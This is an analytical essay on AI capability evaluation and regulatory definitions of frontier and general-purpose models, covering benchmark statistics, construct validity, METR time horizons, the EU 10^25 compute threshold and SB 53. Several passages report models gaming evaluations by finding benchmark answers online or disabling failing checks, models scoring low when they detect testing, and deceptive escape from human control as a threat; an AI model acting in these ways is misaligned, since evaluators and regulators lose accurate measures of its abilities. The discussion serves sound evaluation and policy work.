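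The elicitation method can change the reported figure considerably. Suppose the model finds 30% of the flaws with a plain prompt, 60% with a better one, 75% when it can run the programs and 85% after fine-tuning. The network's guide lets evaluators stop at a level relevant to their purpose, which isn't always the upper limit. Under the Code, a provider worried about criminals who can fine-tune the model should not stop at 60%. If the provider keeps the model on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning, 75% may be a better estimate of what criminals could achieve.

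The Code's standard therefore takes users' abilities into account. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it, since an inexperienced programmer might write malware with the help of a model that could not write it alone. For a law about large-scale risks, what a person can do with the model is arguably more important. The three documents differ mainly in how far a tester must go, which the terms "elicitation" and "optimisation" do not reliably indicate.

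### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Setting aside most of the items for tuning leaves fewer for the final score, which makes it a less certain estimate of performance beyond those items. How uncertain it is depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

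Consider a deterministic model, one that always gives the same answer to the same question, and suppose it gets 80 of 100 items right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no sampling error, because asking the same questions again would produce the same score. But if the 100 items are a random sample from a much larger domain, another sample might have been easier or harder. The standard error of the estimate is then:

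√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

An approximate 95% interval for generalized accuracy is 72% to 88%. Someone who quotes the 80% figure without saying which quantity it estimates could reasonably report it with either no sampling error or a fairly large one.

The distinction can also weaken a claim that one model is better than another. Suppose a second deterministic model gets 86 of the same items right, including ten that the first missed, but misses four that the first got right. It is certainly better on this benchmark. But the evidence that it is better across the wider domain is weak, because the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 3.7 points when used as an estimate for that domain. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, notes that some pairs of real models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

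Keller and colleagues compared ordinary averages with generalized linear mixed models, statistical methods that can estimate hidden abilities and the difficulty of each question. They used simulated data and the results of 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). Both approaches gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed models often gave narrower margins of error. This precision requires more assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check.

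The method also revealed differences that an average hides. A group of models averaged about 83% on both of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one using simple tables of data about penguins and the other asking whether logical arguments were valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their results varied more between questions, so a developer could look for particular kinds of table that caused errors. On the logic task, more of the problem was inconsistent answers to the same question.

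On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' performance. NIST suggests that different questions may be difficult for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either is a reason to be careful about concluding that a model has an expert's ability because it answers "expert" questions.

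Generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, so it may not be the capability that the regulator wants to know about. If the tester planted the same simple type of flaw in all 200 programs, even a very precise estimate would be weak evidence of the model's performance on the subtle flaws in real software. Calculating a standard error also doesn't make the items a random sample. Test writers often choose questions because they are available or easy to mark, and there may be no list of questions for the wider domain to sample from.

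### Whether a test measures the right thing

This is a problem of construct validity, so adding more items of the same kind won't solve it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found recurring problems in how researchers described the property of interest, chose tasks and scored answers. These problems weaken the claims that people base on the benchmarks. A poorly justified benchmark may still measure the right thing, but its users have little reason to assume so.

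The network's guide tells evaluators to define the property precisely, explain why the tasks represent it and compare the test with others for the same property. Harding and Sharadin add that a test should be distinct from tests of other abilities and should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. The regulator might therefore compare a model's scores on planted flaws with its success at finding flaws that programmers made by accident. If the two were unrelated, the planted flaws would be a bad test no matter how many the tester used.

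Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what makes such a test valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) compares three influential accounts and argues for the one that Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955. On their view, a property such as reasoning ability gets its meaning from a network of expected relationships with other properties and observations. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in code should also be fairly good at explaining and repairing code, and its success shouldn't depend on whether the comments are in English or French. If these predictions fail, researchers must change the test or their theory of the ability.

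Borsboom's causal account is stricter, requiring that the ability really exist and that differences in it cause differences in the scores. The paper argues that this is hard to defend for language models, and that the remaining, inferential account gives researchers too little guidance on how to theorise a complex property. Cronbach and Meehl's approach does seem the most workable for now, since testers can check relationships between scores without first settling what a model's "reasoning" consists of. But Borsboom's demand has some force when a model detects that it is being tested. Its scores might all fit the expected relationships and still be too low, and only evidence about what causes its answers would explain why they are low.

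### How scoring rules change the quantity

Even with a good set of tasks, the scoring rule affects what the score represents. The network's guide mentions several ways to combine repeated attempts. As with attack success rates, the score rises if one success in several attempts is enough, while requiring a majority can lower it. If a model has an independent 40% chance of finding a flaw on each of five attempts, the chance that at least three succeed is only about 32%. That figure is closer to the success rate a company would get if it acted only on an answer that most attempts agreed on.

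Cheating can make an even bigger difference. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the calculation treated cheating. The network's guide lists some ways that models cheat, such as searching online for a benchmark's answers or disabling a check that their code has failed.

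The way evaluators score cheating can help explain the gap. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three successes by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out and 70% if they count as successes. Since the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, this task is beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

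On Harding and Sharadin's account, excluding runs where the model cheated would often make sense, because the model was trying to get a passing mark rather than do the task. But excluding them creates the same problem as excluding refusals, since a model may cheat mostly on tasks it cannot do honestly. Counting cheating as failure gives a more cautious estimate of honest ability. A security team would also want to know about the cheating, which may show considerable skill at getting around restrictions. METR had warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so neither of the larger figures is precise.

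A model's benchmark score can depend on its harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The foundation measured 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage the information available to the model as it works.

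The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing Astra with other developers' models. Harding and Sharadin's argument gives some reason to doubt that a common harness is fair, because it may suit some models better than others. But comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score on the standard harness would be less fair, because the rival would have no software tailored to it. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do with the best support available, provided that the tailored harness helps the model keep track of the puzzle and doesn't solve it for the model.

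## Foundation models, general-purpose models and frontier models

Official definitions of powerful AI models generally consider the range of uses a model has, the danger it poses, its rank among existing models, and the amount of computation used to train it. Many definitions combine several of these criteria, and two definitions that share a name can cover very different models. Benchmark scores can show which models are ahead, but lawmakers rarely use them to decide which models need extra rules.

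### Breadth of use

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, has the loosest wording. It defines a foundation model as an AI model "that can be used for or readily adapted to a wide range of tasks". The tasks may all belong to one domain, so a model that works only with medical images can qualify if hospitals can use it for enough different tasks. According to a note, such models are typically trained on a large amount of data, but the definition doesn't require this or set a minimum size or standard of performance.

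*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, uses a stricter definition. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The medical-image model would probably fail because its data is too narrow. The word "designed" also makes the developer's intentions relevant, which could matter if a model built for one purpose turned out to be good at many others.

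The EU uses the term "general-purpose AI model". Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines this as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other systems (European Union, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, July 2026 text). The word "competently" makes this definition more demanding than the ISO draft's, at least on paper.

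Article 3(63) excludes models in research, development or prototyping that are not yet on the market. A model can therefore enter the category on the day it reaches the market, without any change to the model itself, and a laboratory's most capable model may be outside the category for months. Some duties begin earlier. For example, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the Commission's guidelines, states that a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the compute threshold for systemic risk.

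### The Commission's 10^23 guideline

Article 3(63) does not specify how many tasks a model must perform to count as general-purpose. The European Commission decided that a precise list of tasks and capabilities was not feasible, so its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler check. A model is likely to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines single out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but says providers can estimate it fairly easily.

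The figure is based on Recital 98 of the Act, under which a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, in which the correct answers come from the data itself. The Commission looked at eight widely used models of roughly that size and judged 10^23 FLOP to be typical.

The guidelines' own examples show that parameter count and training compute are only loosely related. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the compute threshold because it took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while one with 600 million parameters exceeds it at 1.3 × 10^23. Recital 98, which uses parameter count, suggests the opposite classification for each model. Neither text is decisive, because the recital does not exclude smaller models and the guidelines allow exceptions both above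 and below the threshold.

The consultation draft had suggested a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explains the tenfold increase in a footnote. Several of its earlier examples had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but universities and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, so it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Who trained a model, and why, does not affect how general it is, so the threshold partly reflects whom the Commission wanted to regulate. That is a proper concern for a legal scoping definition, but it makes 10^23 FLOP poor evidence of how much compute a model needs to be general.

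Most of the worked examples cover exceptions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion because it generates text, but it is not a general-purpose model if it only does transcription well. A chess model trained with the same compute does not meet the criterion. A model below 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it is exceptionally general for its size. The paragraph on exceptions has a small drafting slip, describing a "general-purpose AI model" that "is not a general-purpose AI model", but the intended meaning is clear enough.

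The Commission expects to revise the guidelines, but they still seem current. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which covers developments up to July 2026, lists no later guidelines on the subject.

### What "significant generality" leaves unmeasured

Because of the exceptions, somebody still has to decide whether a particular model is general, which the compute figure was supposed to make unnecessary. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act bases the definition on a model's "key functional characteristics", meaning what the model can do. That seems the right basis, but neither the recital nor Article 3 explains how to count tasks.

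A model that translates between any two of 50 languages handles 2,450 combinations of source and target language. One person could count these as 2,450 distinct tasks, since someone who can translate Finnish into Greek may be unable to translate Korean into Welsh. Another could count them all as one task, translation. They could agree on every result the model has ever produced and still disagree about whether its range of tasks is wide.

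The definition also sets no threshold for "competently", so it is unclear whether a model that translates better than a tourist with a phrasebook but worse than a court interpreter translates competently. It also doesn't specify how different the tasks should be. A model that writes 40 kinds of business letter performs more tasks than one that writes letters, diagnoses engine faults and proves theorems, but most people would call the second more general.

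The Commission's guidelines treat image and music models differently but provide no measure that separates the two. They treat text-to-image models as capable of a wide range of tasks because these models can produce many kinds of picture. Yet they give a music generator as an example of a model that may be too narrow to count as general-purpose, though it could presumably write advertising jingles, lullabies and film scores. Recital 99 lists audio alongside images as a flexible kind of content. The difference may be justified, perhaps because people have fewer uses for music.

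In its questions and answers, the European Commission accepts that a model can be general even if its developer tuned it to be especially good at one task. This is sensible, since a chatbot tuned for legal work can usually still write a poem. The Commission has also left open the possibility of using benchmarks to identify general-purpose models, but somebody would first have to choose the tasks in them and decide which ones were distinct.

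### Danger

The US government defined a "dual-use foundation model" by its potential danger as well as its breadth. "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. Executive Order 14110 applied it to models that are trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision, are useful in a wide range of contexts and have "at least tens of billions of parameters". Such a model must also perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. NIST adopted this definition too in its 2024 guide SP 800-218A, which has the term in its title, so the definition remains in NIST guidance even though the order is no longer in force.

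The order gave three examples of dangerous tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A developer could not avoid the definition by adding safeguards. A chatbot that refuses every question about nerve agents but would answer them after a little retraining would still meet the danger condition. This fits Harding and Sharadin's distinction between what a model can do and what a filtered product will do.

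A definition based on danger would match what regulators care about, but nobody can reliably assess a model's danger before training, when its developer may already need to know its duties. The order therefore based its interim reporting duties on training compute, with a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU uses the same 10^23 figure to identify general-purpose models, whereas the order used it to catch narrow models that might help somebody design a pathogen.

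SB 53 directs California officials to align their recommendations with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. As of October 2026, there appears to be no binding federal definition of a frontier model.

### How "frontier" lost its reference to danger

The word "frontier" entered the regulatory debate with a similar meaning. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) used "frontier AI" for "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes, a law firm and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities closely match the three in the later executive order. It also lists the production of highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals.

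The word "could" matters because, in 2023, the authors did not think any released model was dangerous enough, but thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might be. They suggested looking for candidates among models that advanced the state of the art, and perhaps identifying those by their compute. They treated advancing the state of the art as a sign of possible danger, without claiming that it was dangerous in itself. They also admitted that their definition was too imprecise for use in regulation.

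Other writers were already using "frontier" without reference to danger. Anderljung and colleagues quote a definition of frontier models as those "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and different from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The word therefore had more than one meaning in 2023, so later authors did not simply dilute a clear definition.

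The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes frontier models only by their capability relative to other models, as those that "possess cutting-edge capabilities". This description is made in passing, and the guide's terminology list has no entry for them. The guide mentions frontier models to warn evaluators about saturated benchmarks, on which the best models all score so highly that the results no longer separate them. The warning applies whether or not a model is dangerous, since a harmless model can also saturate a benchmark.

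California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It addresses danger separately, under the term "catastrophic risk", which it defines roughly as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must publish how they assess that risk. Because a model can meet the statute's definition of a frontier model without having any dangerous capabilities, the term does not have its 2023 meaning there.

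### Relative and absolute definitions

A relative definition classifies a model by how it compares with other models, while an absolute definition sets a test that each model passes or fails by itself. For example, "the five fastest boats in the harbour" is relative and "boats with over 500 horsepower" is absolute. Under a relative definition, an unchanged model can leave the class because other models improve, just as the fifth-fastest boat drops out of the top five when somebody launches a faster one.

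Suppose five models score 90, 88, 85, 70 and 60 on a test. A rule that covers every model within five points of the top score covers three of them. If a new model scores 97, the same rule covers only that model. An absolute rule that covers every model scoring above 80 goes from covering three models to four, and will eventually cover nearly every model on the market if progress continues.

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to other models, as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". To apply this definition on its own, a regulator would need a way to measure capabilities, a date for the comparison and a rule for how many models count as "most advanced". The Act adds a presumption based on compute partly because the definition supplies none of these. The international network uses an even vaguer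 term, "cutting-edge capabilities", but it does so to give advice, and nobody's legal duties depend on the term.

A model's status can depend on the date of the comparison. A former leader keeps its status forever if it is compared with the models that existed when it was released, but loses it once rivals have moved far enough ahead if it is compared with today's best. The European Commission seems to prefer the second reading in its questions and answers, because it refers to the most advanced models "at any given point in time" and expects the membership of the class to change.

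The models covered by a definition based on danger can also change, but for a different reason. Anderljung and colleagues call frontier AI a "dynamic category" partly because society's defences may improve. For example, a model that can help someone make a particular virus becomes less dangerous once there is a good vaccine. The Commission mentions both advances in the state of the art and society's adaptation as reasons for a model to leave the systemic-risk class, but only adaptation makes people safer.

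Absolute compute thresholds go out of date because developers learn to get more from the same amount of computation, so models below the threshold become more likely to be dangerous over time. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a threshold that falls by a formula as models improve on standard benchmarks, much as some US laws adjust sums of money for inflation. They also consider regulating only models more capable than the best ones already shown to be safe, which is closer to what a regulator wants than a comparison with the market leader. But they point out that a new model trained with less compute could still be more capable because of its data or algorithms, so a regulator may not be able to tell in advance which model will be more capable.

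California defines frontier models by a fixed threshold but aims to cover the most advanced models at any given time. Starting by January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition so that it "applies to foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. All of these criteria favour compute over benchmark rank or danger. The department can only make recommendations, so the 10^26 threshold stays in place until the legislature changes it.

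### Four models that test the definitions

Four imaginary models show how much depends on the choice:

- Last year's leader took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Several rivals have since overtaken it, but it is still on sale.
- The small model has 3 billion parameters and used 5 × 10^22 operations. Its developer made it by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. It does most everyday tasks nearly as well as the larger model.
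- The biology model used 2 × 10^24 operations and learned only from gene and protein sequences. It performs several kinds of biological task and could help somebody make a virus more infectious.
- The open model used 6 × 10^25 operations. Anybody can download it, and it can do what the leading model could do four months ago.

The table assumes that the first and last of these models have at least tens of billions of parameters. Several answers are judgements about vague wording.

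| Definition | Main test | Last year's leader | Small distilled model | Biology model | Open model, four months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC draft, "foundation model" | Breadth | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its tasks are varied enough | Yes |
| EU Article 3(63) with the 10^23 guideline | Breadth, with compute as a sign of it | Yes | Probably, as an exception | Probably not | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110, "dual-use foundation model" | Danger, with breadth and size | If dangerous enough | No, too few parameters | No, too narrow | If dangerous enough |
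| Anderljung and colleagues, "frontier AI" | Possible danger, with breadth and high capability | If it could be dangerous enough | Only if highly capable and possibly dangerous | No, too narrow | If it could be dangerous enough |
| EU Article 3(64), "high-impact capabilities" | Rank | Not if compared with today's best | Probably not | No | Depends how many models count as most advanced |
| International Network, "frontier" | Rank | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
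| SB 53, "frontier model" | Compute, with breadth | Yes | No | No | No |

SB 53 covers last year's leading model but not the open model, although the open model may well be more capable by now. California's legislators seem to have accepted this. They wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

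Open models are the strongest argument against relying on rank to define frontier models. If the best model in June can help someone build a weapon, and open models stay four months behind, then an open model can do so by October. A definition based on rank would by then cover the October leader but not the open model, which is harder to control because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Rules for the leader alone would have provided four months of protection. That time could be valuable if defenders use it, for example to repair the software flaws that the model can find.

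Open models also complicate compute thresholds, because others can continue training them. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested minimum requirements for releasing models one or two orders of magnitude below a threshold. SB 53 partly addresses the problem by counting the original training run together with later modifications. A company that added 5 × 10^25 operations to the open model would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and apparently become the developer of a frontier model, while the company that released the original would have no obligations under that rule.

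Training compute can be a poor guide to the abilities of a small distilled model. Under its guidelines, the European Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train the parent model, so the small model's total excludes most of the compute behind its abilities. The small model can still count as general-purpose in the EU through the exception for unusually general models, but SB 53 has no such exception. Leaving out the parent's compute may often be harmless, because a distilled model can imitate its parent's answers to ordinary questions without inheriting its ability to solve very hard problems, but a regulator would have to test the model to find out.

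Definitions based on breadth work worst for the biology model. The ISO draft can include it because the draft accepts tasks from a single domain. The executive order's definition excludes it, although the reporting rule for biological models would have covered it. Under the EU guidelines, a provider would first have to decide whether a string of letters representing a protein is "text". The Commission's reasons for singling out language suggest that it is not, since people don't use protein sequences to communicate.

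Anderljung and colleagues deliberately excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones, from their definition of frontier models. Their example is a drug-discovery system that identified more than 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for them. They thought more targeted laws would suit such systems better, because the harm is intended or at least foreseeable, whereas a broad model may be harmful in ways its developer did not expect. This approach is reasonable if the targeted laws exist, but it means that falling outside the definition is not enough to show that a model is safe.

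### The dispute over the word "frontier"

Gina Helfrich, who works on the ethics of AI, objects to the word "frontier". She argues that it carries a flattering picture of unexplored territory, in which AI companies are like brave explorers finding what was already there. But a company chooses its model's training data, size and safeguards. If the model can give good advice on poisons, the company looks better saying it "discovered" a dangerous capability than saying it built a model that does this.

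The metaphor also suggests that all developers are moving in roughly the same direction, and SB 53's phrase "behind the frontier" makes sense only if they are. A company that makes a small, reliable model for hospitals may not want to move further in that direction, and could reasonably object to being described as behind.

The best defence of the term "frontier model" is that regulators need a word for models whose properties nobody knows yet. Anderljung and colleagues built their case largely on this point, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and developers may not detect them before release. Calling these systems "dangerous models" would assume a danger that has not been established, while "large models" would leave out the reason for concern. On this view, "frontier" refers to the limit of what anyone knows about a model, including its developers.

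This reply is a good argument for having some term, but a weaker one for "frontier". The AI Act uses "most advanced" and "systemic risk" instead, which don't liken developers to explorers. The definitions that use "frontier" also don't reliably identify the models people understand least. After a year of public use, people probably know far more about last year's leading model than they did at its release, but it is still a frontier model in California. A modest model with a completely new design might be much less well understood, yet fall short on both compute and rank. The 2023 definition came closer to covering unfamiliar models because it also required a model to differ from existing ones, but neither SB 53 nor the international network's guide kept that condition.

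## Systemic risk and the training-compute threshold in EU law

California defines a frontier model by its training compute, so evidence about a model's abilities cannot remove it from the class. The EU AI Act instead treats compute as evidence of ability. It presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the provider may try to prove otherwise. This threshold is the last step in reasoning that starts from "systemic risk", a term long used in banking.

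### From systemic risk to 10^25

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

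Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Neither this definition nor the definition of systemic risk contains a number. In the text on the AI Act Service Desk, the training-compute threshold comes from the presumption in Article 51(2), and the Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk by a decision under Article 51(1)(b).

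Some steps in this chain are definitions, some are legal rules that a provider can contest, and some are claims about the world.

| Step | Source | Type | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities | Article 3(65) | Definition | Nothing could make it false, though it may be badly drawn |
| High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models | Article 3(64) | Definition | Nothing could make it false, though it may be hard to apply |
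| A model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the class with systemic risk | Article 51(1)(a) | Legal rule with room for exceptions | A provider's argument that its model presents no systemic risks |
| A model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities | Article 51(2) | Rebuttable presumption | Evidence that a particular model is not among the most capable |
| Training compute approximates capability | Recital 111 | Empirical claim | Models whose compute and abilities do not match |
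| Systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities | Recital 111 | Apparently an empirical claim | Large-scale harm from an ordinary model, unless the definition rules it out |

Recitals explain the reasons for a law but do not impose duties. *Recital 111*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It limits this claim to the state of the art when the Act entered into force, so the legislators expected the claim to become outdated.

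The recital's claim that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities is harder to test. An old model that caused harm across a continent would be evidence against the claim if "systemic risk" had its everyday meaning. But under the definition in Article 3(65), no such evidence is possible, because harm that an old model can cause just as easily is not specific to high-impact capabilities and so does not count as a systemic risk. A researcher who cited the recital as a finding about AI would be citing a consequence of the Act's definition.

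Lawyers also disagree about whether high-impact capabilities alone put a model in the systemic-risk class. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that a model must also present a systemic risk in the sense of Article 3(65). Otherwise, they point out, a leading model with near-perfect guardrails would be in the class even if it posed no such risk. Under the European Commission's stricter guidelines of July 2025, a model enters the class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and its provider can't remove it by pointing to safeguards. The Commission reasons that the risks remain and that the provider must keep assessing and reducing them.

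The Act allows a provider to argue that a model with high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risks because of its "specific characteristics". If safeguards don't count, few characteristics seem likely to qualify, though one might be that only a handful of customers could ever use the model.

### Contesting the classification

Suppose a company plans a training run and estimates that it will take 3 × 10^25 operations. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold. The Commission expects the estimate before the main training run starts, to two significant figures, with an explanation of the method. The company can send its arguments against classification with the notification.

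The company bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. The Commission asks for benchmark results, which may be forecasts, and strongly advises providers to include details of the model's size, design and training data. A company that notifies early may therefore have to argue about the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. The Commission will compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and consider how far it exceeds the threshold, so the presumption should be easier to challenge for a model trained with 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations than for one trained with 3 × 10^26.

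This procedure suits a model that performs poorly. If the company's model performed no better than models from two years earlier, its benchmark results would be good evidence against the presumption. The duties would continue to apply until the Commission told the company that it had accepted the company's arguments. The company would have to notify the Commission again if the facts changed substantially.

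The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The guidelines describe this review only for designated models and do not explain what happens to a model that was classified because of its training compute and has since fallen far behind newer models.

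This gap affects what Hacker and colleagues call the "moving target problem", in which an unchanged model leaves the class because rivals improve. In practice, the fixed threshold may hide the problem, because an overtaken model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train still exceeds 10^25 and the presumption therefore applies to it.

### Calculating training compute

For many language models, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

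training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. When a model processes a token, it performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives six in total. The formula applies to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

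A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is below the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters that trains on 15.6 trillion tokens needs about:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the threshold. The Austrian regulator RTR reached the same figure for Meta's Llama 3 405B, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The smaller model could also cross the threshold with the same number of parameters if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

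A provider can instead estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running for 100 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold of 10^25, but the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25. Given the permitted error, a model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be above or below the threshold.

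Deciding which operations to count is harder. Recital 111 includes computation used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as generating synthetic data. Synthetic data is training material produced by another AI model or an earlier version of the same one. The guidelines require a provider to count the computation used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data the provider discarded.

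Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model asks the 405-billion-parameter model to write 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best trillion and adds 14 trillion tokens from elsewhere. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the synthetic data costs:

2 × (405 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8.1 × 10^24 operations

Adding the 6.3 × 10^24 operations for training gives 1.44 × 10^25, so the model is above the threshold. If the rule covered only the trillion tokens that the developer kept, the total would be 7.1 × 10^24 and the model would be below it. The total would fall further, to 6.3 × 10^24, if the synthetic data were publicly accessible. The Commission makes this exception because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for text that a developer finds online. But a developer could apparently also lower its total by publishing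 its own synthetic data, although competitors could then use the data too.

The guidelines treat merging and distillation differently. Suppose a developer averages the parameters of two 70-billion-parameter models that it trained separately. It must add up their training compute. The total is 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, though the merged model is no larger than either original and may be no better. A developer that distills a model can leave out the parent model's training compute, but should still count the compute used to generate the parent's outputs, unless those outputs are public.

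Providers can also leave out computation for evaluations and red-teaming, for experiments that only taught their staff something, and for training separate models that score the main model's answers during its training. These exclusions mostly seem reasonable. Counting safety tests, for example, would give providers a reason to run fewer of them.

### Later changes to a model

When another company modifies a released model, for instance by fine-tuning it, the European Commission considers that company the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or more than 5 trillion tokens of further training. If the company cannot find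 or estimate the original compute, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify a model become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". A hospital that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own letters is therefore unlikely to become one. A company that exceeds the compute limit when modifying a model with systemic risk takes on the extra duties for such models, because the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities.

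The one-third criterion is a poor guide to changes in risk. As Harding and Sharadin noted, a little further training can often restore harmful behaviour that a developer has suppressed. A company could therefore remove a model's safeguards, and make it much more dangerous, with far less than a third of the compute used to train it. The Commission could still treat that company as a provider, since the criterion is only indicative and the underlying test mentions systemic risk, but companies are likely to plan around the one-third figure.

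### How well compute tracks capability

Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as a first filter. Developers can estimate compute before training, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. In their view, exceeding a threshold is a reason to examine a model more closely but does not establish how dangerous it is. In the same year, Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, partly because developers kept finding ways to get better results from smaller models. Both arguments could be right if regulators keep adjusting the threshold as that relationship changes.

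Recital 111 sets a rather high standard for the EU's threshold, which should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. Predicting capability and predicting risk are separate empirical steps. Compute might predict capability quite well but risk badly, for instance because one leading model runs in a closely supervised service and another is free to download.

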